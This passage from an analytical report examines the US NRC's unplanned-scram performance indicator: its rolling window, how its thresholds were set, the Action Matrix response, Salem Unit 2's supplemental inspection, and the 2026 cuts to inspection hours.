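Each new quarter replaces the oldest of the four in the window, so a scram counts in the quarter when it happens and in the next three. Because the window moves in whole quarters, scrams on January 1 and December 31 of the same year count together at the year's end, but scrams on March 31 and the following January 1 never do, although they are only nine months apart.

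A plant's color can therefore improve when nothing at the plant has changed. Grand Gulf's five scrams were on May 25, August 8, August 24, November 6 and December 11, 2020. Four of them were still in the window at the end of June 2021, and four scrams give a rate of at least 3.2 even if a reactor runs every hour of the year. So Grand Gulf could not have turned green before the third quarter, however good its repairs were. At the end of September the two August scrams were no longer in the window, and the indicator was green for that quarter.

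The reactor had to avoid a run of new scrams to turn green, so the color was some evidence of improvement. But the calendar determined the earliest possible date, and a reactor with the same faults and better luck would have turned green just as soon. The inspectors provided better evidence when they examined Entergy's corrective actions that September and judged them sufficient.

The window also delays the indicator's response when a reactor's scram rate worsens. If the true average jumps from one scram a year to three, the first quarterly reading after the change still includes nine months of data from before it. For a reactor that runs continuously, the chance of a white or worse reading is about 7 percent after one quarter, 14 percent after two, 24 percent after three and 35 percent after a full year.

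A longer window would give a steadier rate. From 2016 through 2020, Grand Gulf had 15 scrams in about 31,000 critical hours, or 3.4 per 7,000 hours, while its calendar-year rates ranged from 1.1 to 6.3. The five-year figure shows a persistent problem that the green results for 2017 and 2019 would have hidden. But a five-year rate would also respond slowly to a new problem, and an old problem would keep affecting the rating for years after it was fixed. The NRC faced this choice in 2007, when it replaced an older measure with the complications indicator and shortened the window from three years to one so that the result would reflect more current performance.

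## Setting the color thresholds

The scram indicator's white threshold marks an unusually high scram rate, while its yellow and red thresholds are meant to mark specific increases in risk. The indicator turns white above 3.0 because few reactors scrammed that often in the mid-1990s. It turns yellow above 6.0 because the NRC estimated that a scram rate of about that size would raise core damage frequency by 1 in 100,000 a year. It turns red above 25.0, where the estimated increase is about 1 in 10,000 a year.

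### White: an outlier among reactors

According to Travers, NEI supplied charts of the highest value each plant had recorded on each indicator, and the NRC staff picked a round number that left about 95 percent of the plants green. Because the method used each plant's highest value rather than its average, it made some allowance for bad luck.

The staff also considered setting the threshold at the industry mean plus two standard deviations. A few very poor plants would have raised both the mean and the spread, making it easier for every plant to stay green. Counting plants avoids this because the result doesn't depend on how far the worst ones are beyond the threshold. However, for unplanned power changes, the NRC used the mean plus one standard deviation, according to its current technical basis.

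To support a threshold of three scrams a year, the staff cited NEI data showing that the vast majority of plants had stayed below that number for the previous three years. They also cited a draft study that found an average of 2.1 scrams per reactor per year from 1987 through 1995. That average is weak support, because if every reactor had averaged 2.1, about one in six would have had more than three in any given year. The higher scram rates of the late 1980s probably pulled the average up. Elsewhere in the same paper, the staff set aside data from before 1993 because the industry had improved so much since 1990.

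The staff used risk only as a check. The companies' own risk studies had assumed an average of 7.4 scrams a year, so three at one reactor did not concern the staff. White is an early warning, and Lochbaum defends it as one, citing Salem Unit 2, which turned white in the second quarter of 2016 on its fourth scram.

### Yellow and red: added risk

No NRC rule defined unacceptable risk as a number, so the staff took one from Regulatory Guide 1.174, which covers companies that use risk estimates to justify changes to their licenses. Under the guide, the NRC may accept a change that raises core damage frequency by at most 1 in 100,000 a year. The guide is about permanent changes, not a single bad year, but the staff argued that a decline would become permanent if nobody corrected it. They set the yellow threshold at an increase of 1 in 100,000 a year and the red threshold at 1 in 10,000.

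To convert these figures into scrams, analysts raised the scram frequency in probabilistic risk assessments of real plants and recorded how core damage frequency changed. They used seven simplified models built by the NRC and six from licensees. NEI supplied results from another twelve licensee models.

The staff raised the frequencies of some initiating events but left out broken coolant pipes, ruptured steam generator tubes, loss of grid power and failures of support systems, which are all rare but potentially serious. If one of them occurred, the NRC would very probably send inspectors regardless of the indicator's value. The yellow and red thresholds are therefore based on the estimated risk from ordinary scrams.

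The next table gives the results from the NRC and licensee models, in scrams per year. The figures in parentheses come from runs that raised the frequency of only the relatively uncomplicated scrams.

| Plant | Model | Starting rate | Rate that adds 1 in 100,000 | Rate that adds 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Verde | Licensee | 3.3 (2.85) | 5 (6) | Under 30 |
| Comanche Peak | Licensee | 4.3 (2.9) | 5–6 (8.2) | Not given |
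| San Onofre | NRC | 2.49 | 6.4 | About 50 |
| Brunswick | NRC | 2.8 | 7.3 | Over 50 |
| Brunswick | Licensee | 2.4 (2.27) | 8.6 (11.35) | Over 100 |
| Perry | NRC | 2.63 | 9 | Over 50 |
| Kewaunee | NRC | 2.25 | Over 10 | About 35 |
| North Anna | NRC | 2.52 | Over 10 | About 45 |
| Crystal River | NRC | 2.28 | Over 10 | Over 100 |
| Seabrook | NRC | 2.26 | Over 10 | Over 100 |
| Surry | Licensee | 2.75 | Over 10 | Over 100 |
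| River Bend | Licensee | 4.42 | Over 10 | Over 100 |

The licensee model for Crystal River gave no result. At NEI's twelve unnamed plants, it would take between 4.5 and 70 scrams a year to add 1 in 100,000 to the risk. The staff discounted the 4.5 figure because NEI had scaled up all scrams together, including those caused by loss of grid power. They did not discuss another NEI plant with a figure of 4.66, though the same objection applies to it.

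The staff chose 6 as the yellow threshold based on these results. It is near the sensitive end of the range and matches Palo Verde's figure for uncomplicated scrams. The staff made no further allowance for luck because they considered the number only an indicator, not a criterion for regulatory action. This understates the number's role, since a plant's colors help determine how much inspection it gets.

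The paper lists 25 as the red threshold without showing how the staff arrived at it, but 25 is close to the lowest result, Palo Verde's "under 30".

### A worked illustration

The calculation behind the yellow and red thresholds can be reduced to one line:

added risk per year = added scrams per year × chance of core damage per scram

Suppose three reactors each average two scrams a year and differ only in how well they cope with one. The figures are invented.

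| Chance of core damage per scram | Added scrams that add 1 in 100,000 | Yellow above | Red above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200,000 | 2 | 4 | 22 |
| 1 in 400,000 | 4 | 6 | 42 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 12 | 102 |

A reactor that handles scrams five times more safely can have five times as many extra ones for the same added risk. A single yellow threshold of 6 would make the NRC respond too late at the first reactor and too early at the third.

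The same equation can be solved for the chance per scram implied by the staff's results. At Palo Verde, 1.7 extra scrams a year were enough to add 1 in 100,000, which implies about 1 in 170,000 per scram. Perry needed 6.4 extra scrams, or about 1 in 640,000 each. The equation also shows that some entries in the staff's table are rough. Red should take ten times as many extra scrams as yellow, so Kewaunee, which needed more than 10 scrams a year for yellow, should have needed about 80 or more for red, but the table lists about 35.

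The starting rate also matters, because the risk criterion concerns an increase while the threshold is a total. The NEI plant at 4.5 started at 1.4 scrams a year, so its allowed increase was 3.1. Palo Verde's allowed increase was almost the same in its run with uncomplicated scrams, at 3.15, but it started at 2.85 and so reached 6. The threshold therefore matches the criterion only for a reactor that starts near the rates in the models.

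The thresholds also treat each indicator separately. When the staff set all the modeled indicators for Brunswick at their white thresholds at once, core damage frequency rose by less than 1 in a million. With all of them at their yellow thresholds, it rose by 14 to 21 in a million, above the 10 in a million that defines yellow. The staff concluded that two or more white indicators should count for more than a single white indicator.

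### Thresholds for complicated scrams

The 1999 plan had a second scram indicator, for "risk-significant" scrams over three years. Its sensitivity studies tested higher frequencies of scrams in which a plant loses its normal means of removing heat, and the results varied far more between plant designs than they had for ordinary scrams. Palo Verde reached the yellow criterion at 1.15 such scrams a year, Comanche Peak at 3.5, Surry at 3.6, Brunswick at 5.2 and River Bend at about 70.

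Palo Verde is so sensitive because it lacks a fallback called feed and bleed, in which operators pump water into the reactor and let it carry heat out through relief valves. If normal heat removal fails, the plant depends entirely on its auxiliary feedwater pumps. The staff set the yellow threshold for other plants at 10 scrams in three years and planned to treat plants without feed and bleed separately. The planned white threshold was 4, but the NRC cut it to 2 in March 2000 after a review of newer data.

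In 2007 the NRC replaced this measure with the complications indicator, which turns white above 1.0, meaning at the second complicated scram in four quarters. Applied to industry data from 1995 to 2000, the new threshold would have turned about 5 percent of plants white. The NRC also tested the criteria on scrams from 2003 to mid-2006 that it had analyzed as accident precursors or examined in special inspections. Every scram for which the NRC had enough information met the criteria. The indicator has no yellow or red threshold because the NRC could not tie it directly to risk.

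### Comparing the indicators with earlier ratings

Before the new process began, the staff checked whether its indicators would have singled out the plants that already worried the agency. It chose 17 reactors that senior managers had placed in four groups:

- **Superior:** Callaway and both Vogtle units.
- **Average:** Davis-Besse, Three Mile Island Unit 1 and both Point Beach units.
- **Declining:** Cooper, Hope Creek and both D.C. Cook units.
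- **Watch list:** Crystal River 3, Indian Point 3, Maine Yankee and the three Millstone units.

The staff also used 16 unnamed plants from an earlier NEI comparison, bringing the total to 33. Together, the indicators separated poor plants from superior ones. Watch-list plants typically had two or three indicators well into white, and superior plants had at most one. Average plants were harder to classify. Five of the six average plants were outside green on the indicator for unavailable safety equipment, a larger share than in any other group.

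The count of safety system failures matched the managers' judgments best. That indicator had been white at some time between 1993 and 1997 for all 14 watch-list plants, four of the seven declining ones, two of the six average ones and none of the superior ones. Unplanned power changes were the next best match. The staff said the scram indicator did "a pretty good job" of separating the groups, but it identified only about a third of the watch-list plants.

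The staff also asked what would happen if it moved the white threshold. The following breakdown comes from the highest yearly count it listed for each plant:

| White if scrams in a year exceed | Superior (6) | Average (6) | Declining (7) | Watch list (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 would have flagged one more plant in each group. A threshold of 1 would have flagged four of the six superior plants and still missed five on the watch list. So 3 was a sensible choice for that period, and no other threshold would have made scrams alone a good way to identify poor plants.

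The scram indicator did worse as an early warning. It was not white for any of the 14 plants in the year before each went on the watch list, while the indicator for safety system failures was white for six and the one for power changes was white for three. The staff also looked at 11 events from 1995 through 1997 in which the chance of core damage had exceeded 1 in 100,000. Only one, at Comanche Peak, followed a year with a white scram count.

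The staff acknowledged most of the comparison's limits. It assumed that the senior managers had identified the right plants at the right time, although the new process was meant to reduce reliance on this kind of judgment. The definitions had also changed since the NRC collected the data, and the older scram indicator did not include manual scrams. For about half the watch-list plants, the staff expected inspections rather than indicators to find the problems, so missing those problems is weak evidence against the scram count.

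### One threshold for unlike reactors

The NRC staff itself raised the objection to generic thresholds. It cited significant differences in the risk models and proposed further studies to decide whether each class of design, or even each plant, should have its own values. In the 2004 edition of its technical basis, the NRC wrote that a more risk-informed process would set plant-specific thresholds from detailed models of individual plants. It already had about 60 of these models and had checked about 30 with the licensees. In the current edition, the NRC still writes that the same value may represent considerably different risk at different plants, but it omits the sentence about plant-specific thresholds.

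The NRC did this for backup safety systems when it replaced the old unavailability indicators with an index based on plant models. The scram thresholds are still the same for every reactor. A uniform white threshold is easy to defend because it compares reactors with one another and doesn't measure the risk at any of them.

The yellow threshold is meant to mark the point where scrams have added 1 in 100,000 to a reactor's yearly chance of core damage, but for some plants it is wrong. Most of the modeled reactors turn yellow before they reach that point, which errs on the side of caution. Palo Verde is an exception. In one of its two runs, it reached that point at 5 scrams a year, when the indicator would still be white.

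Plant-specific thresholds would depend on the model used to calculate them. Brunswick's yellow threshold would be 7.3 by the NRC's model and 8.6 by the company's, so a company close to the threshold could dispute the model as well as the scram. With a single published number, anyone can check a reactor's color from two figures. That simplicity seems worth some loss of accuracy, though a lower yellow threshold for the few most sensitive designs would add little complexity.

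### A norm from the 1990s

The white threshold marks a scram rate that was unusual in the mid-1990s, and reactors now scram much less often. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports clear evidence of long-term improvement across the fleet since 2000. The current technical basis still uses the original scram thresholds.

Applied today, the staff's original method might put the white threshold at 2 scrams a year. This rough estimate assumes that every reactor runs all year and averages 0.5 scrams a year, the industry figure from Region IV. Over three years, about 96 percent of reactors would never have more than two scrams in a year, which satisfies the 95 percent rule, and 99.5 percent would never have more than three. Real reactors differ from one another, so the actual percentages would be somewhat lower.

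One argument for leaving the threshold alone is that if the NRC redrew it every few years, about 5 percent of reactors would always be beyond it, however safe the fleet became, and companies would have to keep adjusting to a new standard. With a fixed threshold, every reactor can be green. But the NRC has lowered thresholds before. In 2000, it halved the threshold for risk-significant scrams and cut the one for power changes from 8 to 6.

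Lowering the white threshold from 3 to 2 would cause more false alarms. Among 100 reactors that average 0.5 scrams, one or two would turn white at a typical year-end, compared with one every six years now. In return, the indicator would flag a reactor that averages three scrams 58 percent of the time, up from 35 percent. This looks like a good trade, especially since the commissioners voted in March 2026 for a leaner inspection program. The benchmark gives weaker support for the change, because the extra plants caught at the lower threshold were evenly split between the better two groups and the worse two. But those plants came from a fleet in which three scrams in a year was less unusual.

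The yellow threshold may be out of date too, but it is harder to say whether it is too high or too low. Most of the models started at two to three scrams a year. If a reactor now starts at 0.5 and four more scrams would raise its risk by 1 in 100,000, it should turn yellow at 4.5. But each scram may also have become less dangerous. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) credits fewer upsets and more reliable equipment with cutting modeled risk to between a third and a seventh of its former level at representative plants. NEI speaks for the industry, but it bases the figure on NRC risk models. More reliable equipment would raise the number of scrams needed for yellow, and only new sensitivity studies could show whether that outweighs the lower starting rate.

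### A red threshold nobody reaches

The NRC left the red threshold out of several other indicators but kept it for scrams because the models could connect them to a rise in core damage frequency. The threshold of 25 scrams in a year is higher than any reactor could realistically reach because an ordinary scram adds so little risk that it takes dozens to meet the red criterion. The dangerous scrams are those in which something else fails, and the NRC planned to inspect them individually.

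The red threshold does little harm as long as readers know that the indicator has only three colors in practice. But the display shows four, so a reactor that has never been red on scrams may look as though it has passed a difficult test.

### The same numbers in Taiwan

*The Thresholds of Performance Indicator*, a page that Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission last updated in January 2024, lists the same scram thresholds of 3.0, 6.0 and 25. Taiwan's list resembles an early version of the American one. It still includes scrams with loss of normal heat removal, the measure the NRC replaced in 2007. Taiwan has also added its own measures on liquid radioactive waste.

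The yellow and red thresholds can apply in another country if its reactors respond to scrams much as the modeled American ones do. Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission could test this with its own risk models. The white threshold is harder to transfer. Taiwan has never operated more than six power reactors at once, and 5 percent of six is less than one reactor, so the staff's method could not have produced a threshold there. In Taiwan, white means that a reactor scrams more than nearly all American reactors did in the mid-1990s.

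Such an outside standard may be useful to a small fleet, which has too few reactors to establish its own norm. But whether the standard picks out unusual reactors depends on the local scram rate. If reactors in the adopting country average 2.5 scrams a year, about a quarter of them will be rated white in an ordinary year. If they average 0.3, a reactor whose rate rose tenfold would still be rated green more often than not.

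## Responding when a threshold is crossed

Lochbaum recalls that under SALP, a plant on the watch list got little more than observation. The Reactor Oversight Process commits the NRC in advance to a response, using a table called the Action Matrix. The NRC places each reactor in one of five columns according to its colors, and the column determines how much extra inspection the reactor gets and which officials meet with the company.

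### The Action Matrix, column by column

The NRC uses performance indicators and inspection findings to place each reactor in a column of the matrix. If a reactor is beyond Column 1, the NRC adds a supplemental inspection to the baseline program. The current rules are in Chapter 0305 of the inspection manual, the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), issued on May 14.

| Column | What puts a reactor there | Supplemental inspection | Who meets the company | Way out |
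|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee Response | All inputs green, apart from white findings the company identified itself | None | No special meeting | Not applicable |
| 2. Regulatory Response | One or more other white inputs | 95001 | Branch chief or division director | Pass the inspection |
| 3. Degraded Performance | One yellow input | 95002 | Regional administrator or designee | Pass the inspection |
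| 4. Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone | Two or more yellow inputs, or one red | 95003 | Executive director for operations or designee; also the commissioners, normally within six months | Pass the inspection and complete the agreed improvements |
| 5. Unacceptable Performance | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the company will protect the public | Separate process for troubled plants that are shut down | Executive director or designee, and the commissioners | Resolve the problems before restart |

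In Column 2, the company must find out what went wrong and correct it. Inspectors then judge whether it has understood the causes, looked for the same weakness elsewhere in the plant, and chosen remedies that will prevent a repeat. In Column 3, the company must also ask whether its safety culture, meaning whether its people give safety problems the attention they deserve, contributed to the problem. Inspectors assess for themselves how far the problem extends. In Column 4, an outside party assesses the safety culture, and the company's commitments go into a formal letter. The NRC uses judgment, rather than any combination of colors, to place a reactor in Column 5, and orders it to shut down.

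A white scram indicator alone puts a reactor in Column 2, and a yellow one puts it in Column 3. A red one would put it in Column 4, though no reactor could realistically scram often enough to reach red. The Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts reached Column 4 in September 2015 after a series of unplanned shutdowns and concerns about its relief valves, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NRC Maintains Pilgrim is Operating Safely* (2016). The NRC scheduled three inspections to decide whether Pilgrim could keep running.

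A reactor stays in Column 2 or 3 until the company passes an inspection, even if the indicator improves first. If old scrams drop out of the four-quarter window and the indicator turns green before the inspection, the NRC opens a "parallel" finding of the original color to keep the reactor in its column. If the company fails the inspection, the inspectors come back. Once it passes, an indicator that is still white no longer counts in the matrix, although another scram that turned it yellow would put the reactor in Column 3. After a reactor leaves Column 4, the NRC may continue some of the extra oversight for up to two years.

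The NRC loosened the entry rules in 2026. *Oversight of Nuclear Power Plant Safety Has Improved, but Refinements Are Needed* (2006), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, reproduces an older version of the matrix in which two white inputs in one cornerstone, or any three, put a reactor in Column 3. Now a reactor stays in Column 2 no matter how many white inputs it has, although a company with several in one cornerstone must also look for shared causes. White findings that a company identified itself no longer count in the matrix.

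According to the NRC's *Change Notice 26-022* (2026), the changes carry out the commissioners' decision on a 2025 staff paper. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2026) shows that two of the five commissioners approved that paper, and the other three approved parts of it and disapproved others. The law firm Morgan Lewis's article *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* explains that the first change makes the response to white inputs better match their safety significance and that the second gives companies an incentive to look for problems.

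The first change reverses the staff's 1999 conclusion that several white indicators should count for more than one. The Brunswick model, in which several white indicators together added little risk, gives the change some support. But trouble in several areas at once is a stronger warning than trouble in one.

### Salem Unit 2, from the fourth scram to close-out

Salem Unit 2 had five scrams in just under thirteen months. The NRC's supplemental inspection report, *Salem Generating Station Unit 2* (2017), describes their causes.

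| Date | Cause |
|---|---|
| August 5, 2015 | A relay failed to isolate a faulty pump motor, and a reactor coolant pump lost power. |
| February 4, 2016 | A generator protection relay had drifted from its setting and tripped the generator. |
| February 14, 2016 | Water from the generator's cooling system dripped onto a relay and shorted it. |
| June 28, 2016 | A loose wire in a recently replaced transformer caused an intermittent electrical fault. |
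| August 31, 2016 | A cooler gasket blew out and sprayed brackish water onto a reactor coolant pump's electrical connection. |

The fourth scram turned the indicator white for the second quarter of 2016. The report gives the color but not the rate, which must have been between 3.2 and 6.0.

On August 31, the NRC wrote to PSEG, the plant's owner, to say that Unit 2 would need a supplemental inspection. The same day, Unit 2 had its fifth scram. The indicator's color did not change, because by the end of that quarter the first scram had left the window and the count was still four. The two February scrams left the window in the first quarter of 2017, and the indicator turned green with two scrams remaining.

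Unit 2 nevertheless stayed in Column 2. PSEG told the NRC on July 27, 2017 that it was ready for the inspection, and two inspectors and an observer were at the plant from September 11 to 15. They found no significant weaknesses and held the required meeting with plant managers on the last day. The NRC returned Unit 2 to Column 1 on October 24, almost sixteen months after the fourth scram. The NRC spent thirteen of those months waiting for PSEG to say it was ready. This was a slow response to what is meant to be an early warning, although inspectors cannot judge an analysis that the company has not finished.

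### What the color added

Much of what follows a scram does not depend on the indicator. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for February 14, 2016* (2016) shows that PSEG notified the agency within two and a quarter hours of the February 14 trip. PSEG also investigated each scram, and the inspectors stationed at Salem followed up and issued three violations of very low significance in 2016 for lapses related to three of the five scrams. After a more serious event, the NRC can order a special inspection based on what happened rather than on the plant's color, so one bad scram at a green reactor can get more scrutiny than several ordinary ones.

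None of Salem's five scrams was serious. The safety systems worked, the operators responded correctly, and the inspectors found no complications. In the plant's risk model, trips like these make up only about 10 percent of the initiating events that raise core damage frequency. Anyone who reviewed the five scrams one at a time would have seen unrelated equipment faults. Because the indicator turned white, PSEG also had to analyze the pattern. PSEG found that managers had paid too little attention to equipment reliability and that the plant's system for correcting known problems was weak.

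The coming inspection also led PSEG to reopen explanations that the NRC had already accepted. PSEG had reported no definite cause for the August 2015 scram, and the NRC had closed the case. While preparing for the inspection, PSEG concluded that the relay had failed because of age or foreign material. It had blamed the February 4 scram on a relay that drifted from its setting. When it reviewed that scram again, it found that the same type of relay had tripped Unit 1 in 2012 and that it had not taken adequate corrective action then.

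The extra inspection was small. Two people spent a week at the plant, roughly 80 hours of work, while the NRC reported 6,150 hours of inspection and related work at Salem's two reactors in 2016. PSEG had far more to do, with six analyses and about 150 follow-up actions. The supplemental inspection seems to have worked mainly by giving the company a deadline and checking its work.

But the same treatment had already failed once at Salem. Unit 1's scram indicator had turned white after four scrams in 2014 and 2015, and the unit had its own supplemental inspection in August 2015. Unit 2's series of scrams began that same month, and its indicator was white within a year. PSEG later admitted that its earlier effort had focused on regaining margin to the threshold instead of making the equipment more reliable. Regulatory affairs staff had dominated the analysis, and some promised remedies had changed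 without proper review by senior managers.

The 2017 inspectors had more reason to be confident, because PSEG was now repairing and replacing equipment. It had found more than 700 components whose failure could scram a reactor and planned modifications to eliminate 61 of these weak points. But many of the modifications would take several refueling cycles, so the inspectors closed the case before anyone could know whether the plan had worked.

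### How often reactors leave green

From 2001 through 2005, companies sent in more than 30,000 indicator readings, and GAO counted 156 outside green, all of them white. The total covers fifteen indicators, and an indicator that stayed white for three consecutive quarters counted three times. Of the 103 reactors, 46 had no indicator outside green during those years.

GAO did not publish a separate total for scrams, but its figures set an upper limit on how many scram readings were white. Eleven of the fifteen indicators were white at least once, so at most 146 of the white readings were for scrams. That is at most about 7 percent of the roughly 2,060 scram readings the fleet produced in those five years.

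White readings have since become much rarer. According to King, the average yearly number of indicators outside green fell by 86 percent from 2000–2014 to 2015–2024. Every such reading in the later period involved a disturbance to the running plant. This suggests that the indicators for scrams, complicated scrams and power changes are nearly the only ones that still move out of green.

Extra oversight was common in the early years, because inspection findings could trigger it too. In the five years GAO reviewed, 79 of the 103 reactors received some, and five reached the highest level at which a reactor may still run. For 2025, Nuclear Engineering International reports 90 of 95 reactors in Column 1 and five in Column 2: Hope Creek, South Texas Unit 2, Summer, and both Watts Bar units. The two figures are not directly comparable, because GAO counted every reactor that had extra oversight at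 any time in the five years.

### From fewer scrams to fewer inspections

Until recently, the NRC used scram counts mainly to add inspections at individual reactors. In February 2026, its staff used the fleet-wide trend in scrams to support cutting inspections at all reactors.

Congress asked the NRC in the ADVANCE Act of 2024 to identify improvements in its oversight, and the president ordered it in May 2025 to revise the process to reduce unnecessary burdens. The staff first planned to design a better set of indicators and then cut inspections in the areas the new set covered. It dropped this plan after meetings with the industry, which said the NRC already had access to the plant data it needed. King wrote that replacing the whole set would not bring the expected benefits. The staff decided instead to review indicators one at a time starting in January 2026, and turned to the inspections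 themselves. The industry proposed retiring the complications indicator in 2026.

King cited four trends:

- Since 2020, reactors have scrammed about half as often per year as in the first five years of the process.
- Events that the NRC classes as possible precursors of core damage have fallen by about 60 percent in 25 years.
- Inspection findings above green have averaged about 70 percent fewer per year since 2015 than before.
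- Indicators outside green are down by 86 percent.

King acknowledged that scrams have edged up again in the latest years of the data, which end in 2024. The fleet has shrunk since 2000, with thirteen reactors closing and four starting or restarting, but the staff found essentially the same trends per reactor.

The resulting 38 percent cut refers to yearly hours of direct baseline inspection at a typical site with two pressurized-water reactors.

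| Area | Previous hours | Proposed hours | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | 348 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | 81 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | 44 |
| Security | 287 | 149 | 138 |
| Indicator checks, problem resolution and event follow-up | 327 | 165 | 162 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | 773 |

The 38 percent reduction includes security inspection, although the Morgan Lewis article describes it as a cut in safety inspection, with a separate cut of about half in security. Without security, the reduction is about 37 percent. The security estimate is the low end of a range that went up to 170 hours, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026).

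Some of the reduction predates the 2026 paper. In July 2025, the NRC told inspectors to aim for the minimum number of samples in each procedure instead of the average. The 38 percent reduction is therefore measured from the old program's average effort to the new program's minimum. Inspectors may exceed that minimum when a plant's performance warrants it.

The commissioners approved the plan on March 25, 2026, with two important changes. The staff had proposed a 175-hour engineering inspection every year, but the commissioners made it every three years. The staff had also wanted to end the team inspection of how well companies find and correct their own problems. The commissioners kept it, but with two fewer inspectors, a narrower scope and a three-year interval. A procedure the NRC (2026) issued in September allots 64 to 81 hours per site for this team inspection. If nothing else in the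 staff's estimate changed, these two decisions would bring the total to about 1,150 hours, a cut of roughly 43 percent. The NRC (2026) still gave the figure as 38 percent when it announced the decision.

The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), the revised manual chapter for the whole inspection program, took effect on July 1. The staff must now inform the commissioners of most further changes but no longer need their approval.

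### Does the trend justify the cut?

The NRC has a reasonable case for cutting inspections. Scrams fell by half while baseline inspection hours fell by only about 7 percent, and inspectors using some of the procedures it cut had found few problems for years. Two resident inspectors will remain at each plant, and the staff will keep following up on individual disturbances, so no scram should go unexamined. Chairman Ho Nieh said the changes "right-size our oversight program". The commissioners also said the NRC could adjust the inspections again if safety declined significantly.

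Part of the case for cutting baseline inspection hours depends on plants continuing to perform well with less inspection. King credits the improvement to plant modifications, better maintenance and fewer components whose failure alone can scram a reactor. PSEG worked to remove such components at Salem while the plant was under supplemental inspection, so the NRC's oversight probably contributed too. But the cut does not affect supplemental inspections, and one plant is too little evidence to judge how much the baseline program contributes. King concedes that nobody can calculate exactly how many hours are needed.

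Scrams also bear directly on only one of the seven cornerstones. They have little to do with emergency planning or security, where the staff proposed cutting inspection hours by 56 percent and 48 percent, respectively. For those areas, King relies on inspection records that show few significant problems. These records are better evidence than the scram trend, but the cuts would leave the NRC with less of this evidence, because inspectors find fewer problems when they look less often.

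King lists similar risks among the plan's drawbacks. Without large team inspections, the NRC may miss hidden faults and be slower to notice early decline. GAO had criticized the oversight process for this slowness in 2006.

The NRC will now depend more on its indicators, but it has not extended them. It is also ending the separate procedure for verifying them and moving the essential checks into other inspections. King reports that the procedure had led to very few violations, few of which affected a plant's column. Because a scram would be hard to hide, this change matters less for the scram count than for indicators that are harder to check.

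A new standard for recording inspection findings is more worrying. In the initiating events cornerstone, a deficiency that caused a scram will still count as a finding, but one that might cause a scram later will usually be classed as minor. The company must still correct a minor deficiency, but it will not add to the published record of findings. Findings can warn of trouble before a scram, but under the new standard more of them will come afterward. The NRC's Region III office did not concur with the paper, which also mentions a formal objection to the new standard. The objection is not public.

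The staff plans to review the effects by December 2028, and the commissioners have asked for a broader assessment of all the regulatory changes together. In both reviews, it will be hard to compare the years before and after the changes. The NRC now records fewer findings, and fewer reactors will enter Column 3 because white inputs no longer combine to move them there. Inspections were also disrupted just before the new program began. According to *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026), the government shutdown in late 2025 helped turn the NRC's measure of completed baseline inspections red.

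The definition of a scram has not changed, so the count will be one of the better measures available to the reviewers. But it can reveal only a large decline in safety. Suppose 95 reactors average 0.5 scrams a year each, or about 48 in all. Chance alone would typically move the yearly total up or down by about seven, so the slight recent rise may be due to chance. If the NRC treated 60 scrams in a year as a warning, it would have a false alarm less than once in twenty years. Within a year, it would detect a 50 percent rise in the underlying rate about nine times out of ten, but a 20 percent rise only about one time in three. With two years of data and a threshold equally unlikely to give a false alarm, it would still detect the smaller rise only about 60 percent of the time.

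## Counting manual and complicated shutdowns without distorting decisions

When the NRC chose its performance indicators, it wanted each one to encourage appropriate action by the companies and by the agency itself, a criterion it still lists in its technical basis. The scram indicator might fail this criterion in two ways. Counting manual scrams might make operators reluctant to scram a reactor. Counting all scrams alike might draw attention to plants with many harmless scrams and away from plants with a few dangerous ones.

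### The worry about manual scrams

On March 28, 2000, a few days before the NRC extended the new process to all reactors, senior managers from the agency and the industry met to discuss manual scrams. According to the NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summary 2002-04* (2002), some industry representatives feared that an operator who should trip the reactor might hold back because the scram would count against the plant.

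Suppose a crew sees the water level falling and estimates a probability p that the reactor will trip automatically if they wait. Tripping the reactor manually now adds one scram to the count. Waiting adds p on average, so it lowers the expected count by 1 − p. That difference is only 0.1 if an automatic trip is 90 percent likely, but 0.7 if it is 30 percent likely. The worry therefore mainly concerns doubtful cases, in which the crew think they can recover but may be wrong.

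Even then, the crew has little to gain by avoiding a manual scram. Most scrams leave the indicator green, so one more matters most at a reactor that is already close to a threshold. Written procedures specify when operators should trip the reactor. A trip also costs the company electricity sales whether or not the NRC counts it, so operators had a reason to hesitate long before 2000. And if the NRC left out manual scrams, it would miss real upsets, because a manual scram disturbs the plant as an automatic one does.

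Nobody seems to have identified a case in which an operator hesitated to trip a reactor because the scram would count. The industry raised hesitation as a possibility, and two years later the NRC was still describing it as a suggestion. Operators have continued to trip reactors by hand, as they did at Grand Gulf in August 2020 and at Cook in May 2022, and in both cases the company asked for an exemption afterward. Companies do care about the count. PSEG admitted that its first response to Salem's scrams had focused on regaining margin to the threshold. But that response came from office staff with months to think, so it is weak evidence of how a control room crew would act with minutes or seconds.

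The lack of a known case is weak evidence that the count doesn't influence crews, because a trip that a crew delayed or never made may leave no clear record. Comparing reactors one scram short of white with the rest of the fleet would be a better test. If the count influenced crews, manual trips should make up a smaller share of scrams at reactors near the threshold.

### The 2000 pilot

The industry proposed replacing "scrams" with "reactor shutdowns" in two indicators, "unplanned scrams per 7,000 critical hours" and the count of scrams with loss of normal heat removal. A working group of NRC and industry managers refined the proposal and planned a six-month trial, which began in October 2000. The NRC refers to 13 pilot plants but names 12, which have 21 reactors in total: FitzPatrick, Salem, Hope Creek, Shearon Harris, Farley, Vogtle, Hatch, Dresden, Prairie Island, Palo Verde, Diablo Canyon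 and Fort Calhoun.

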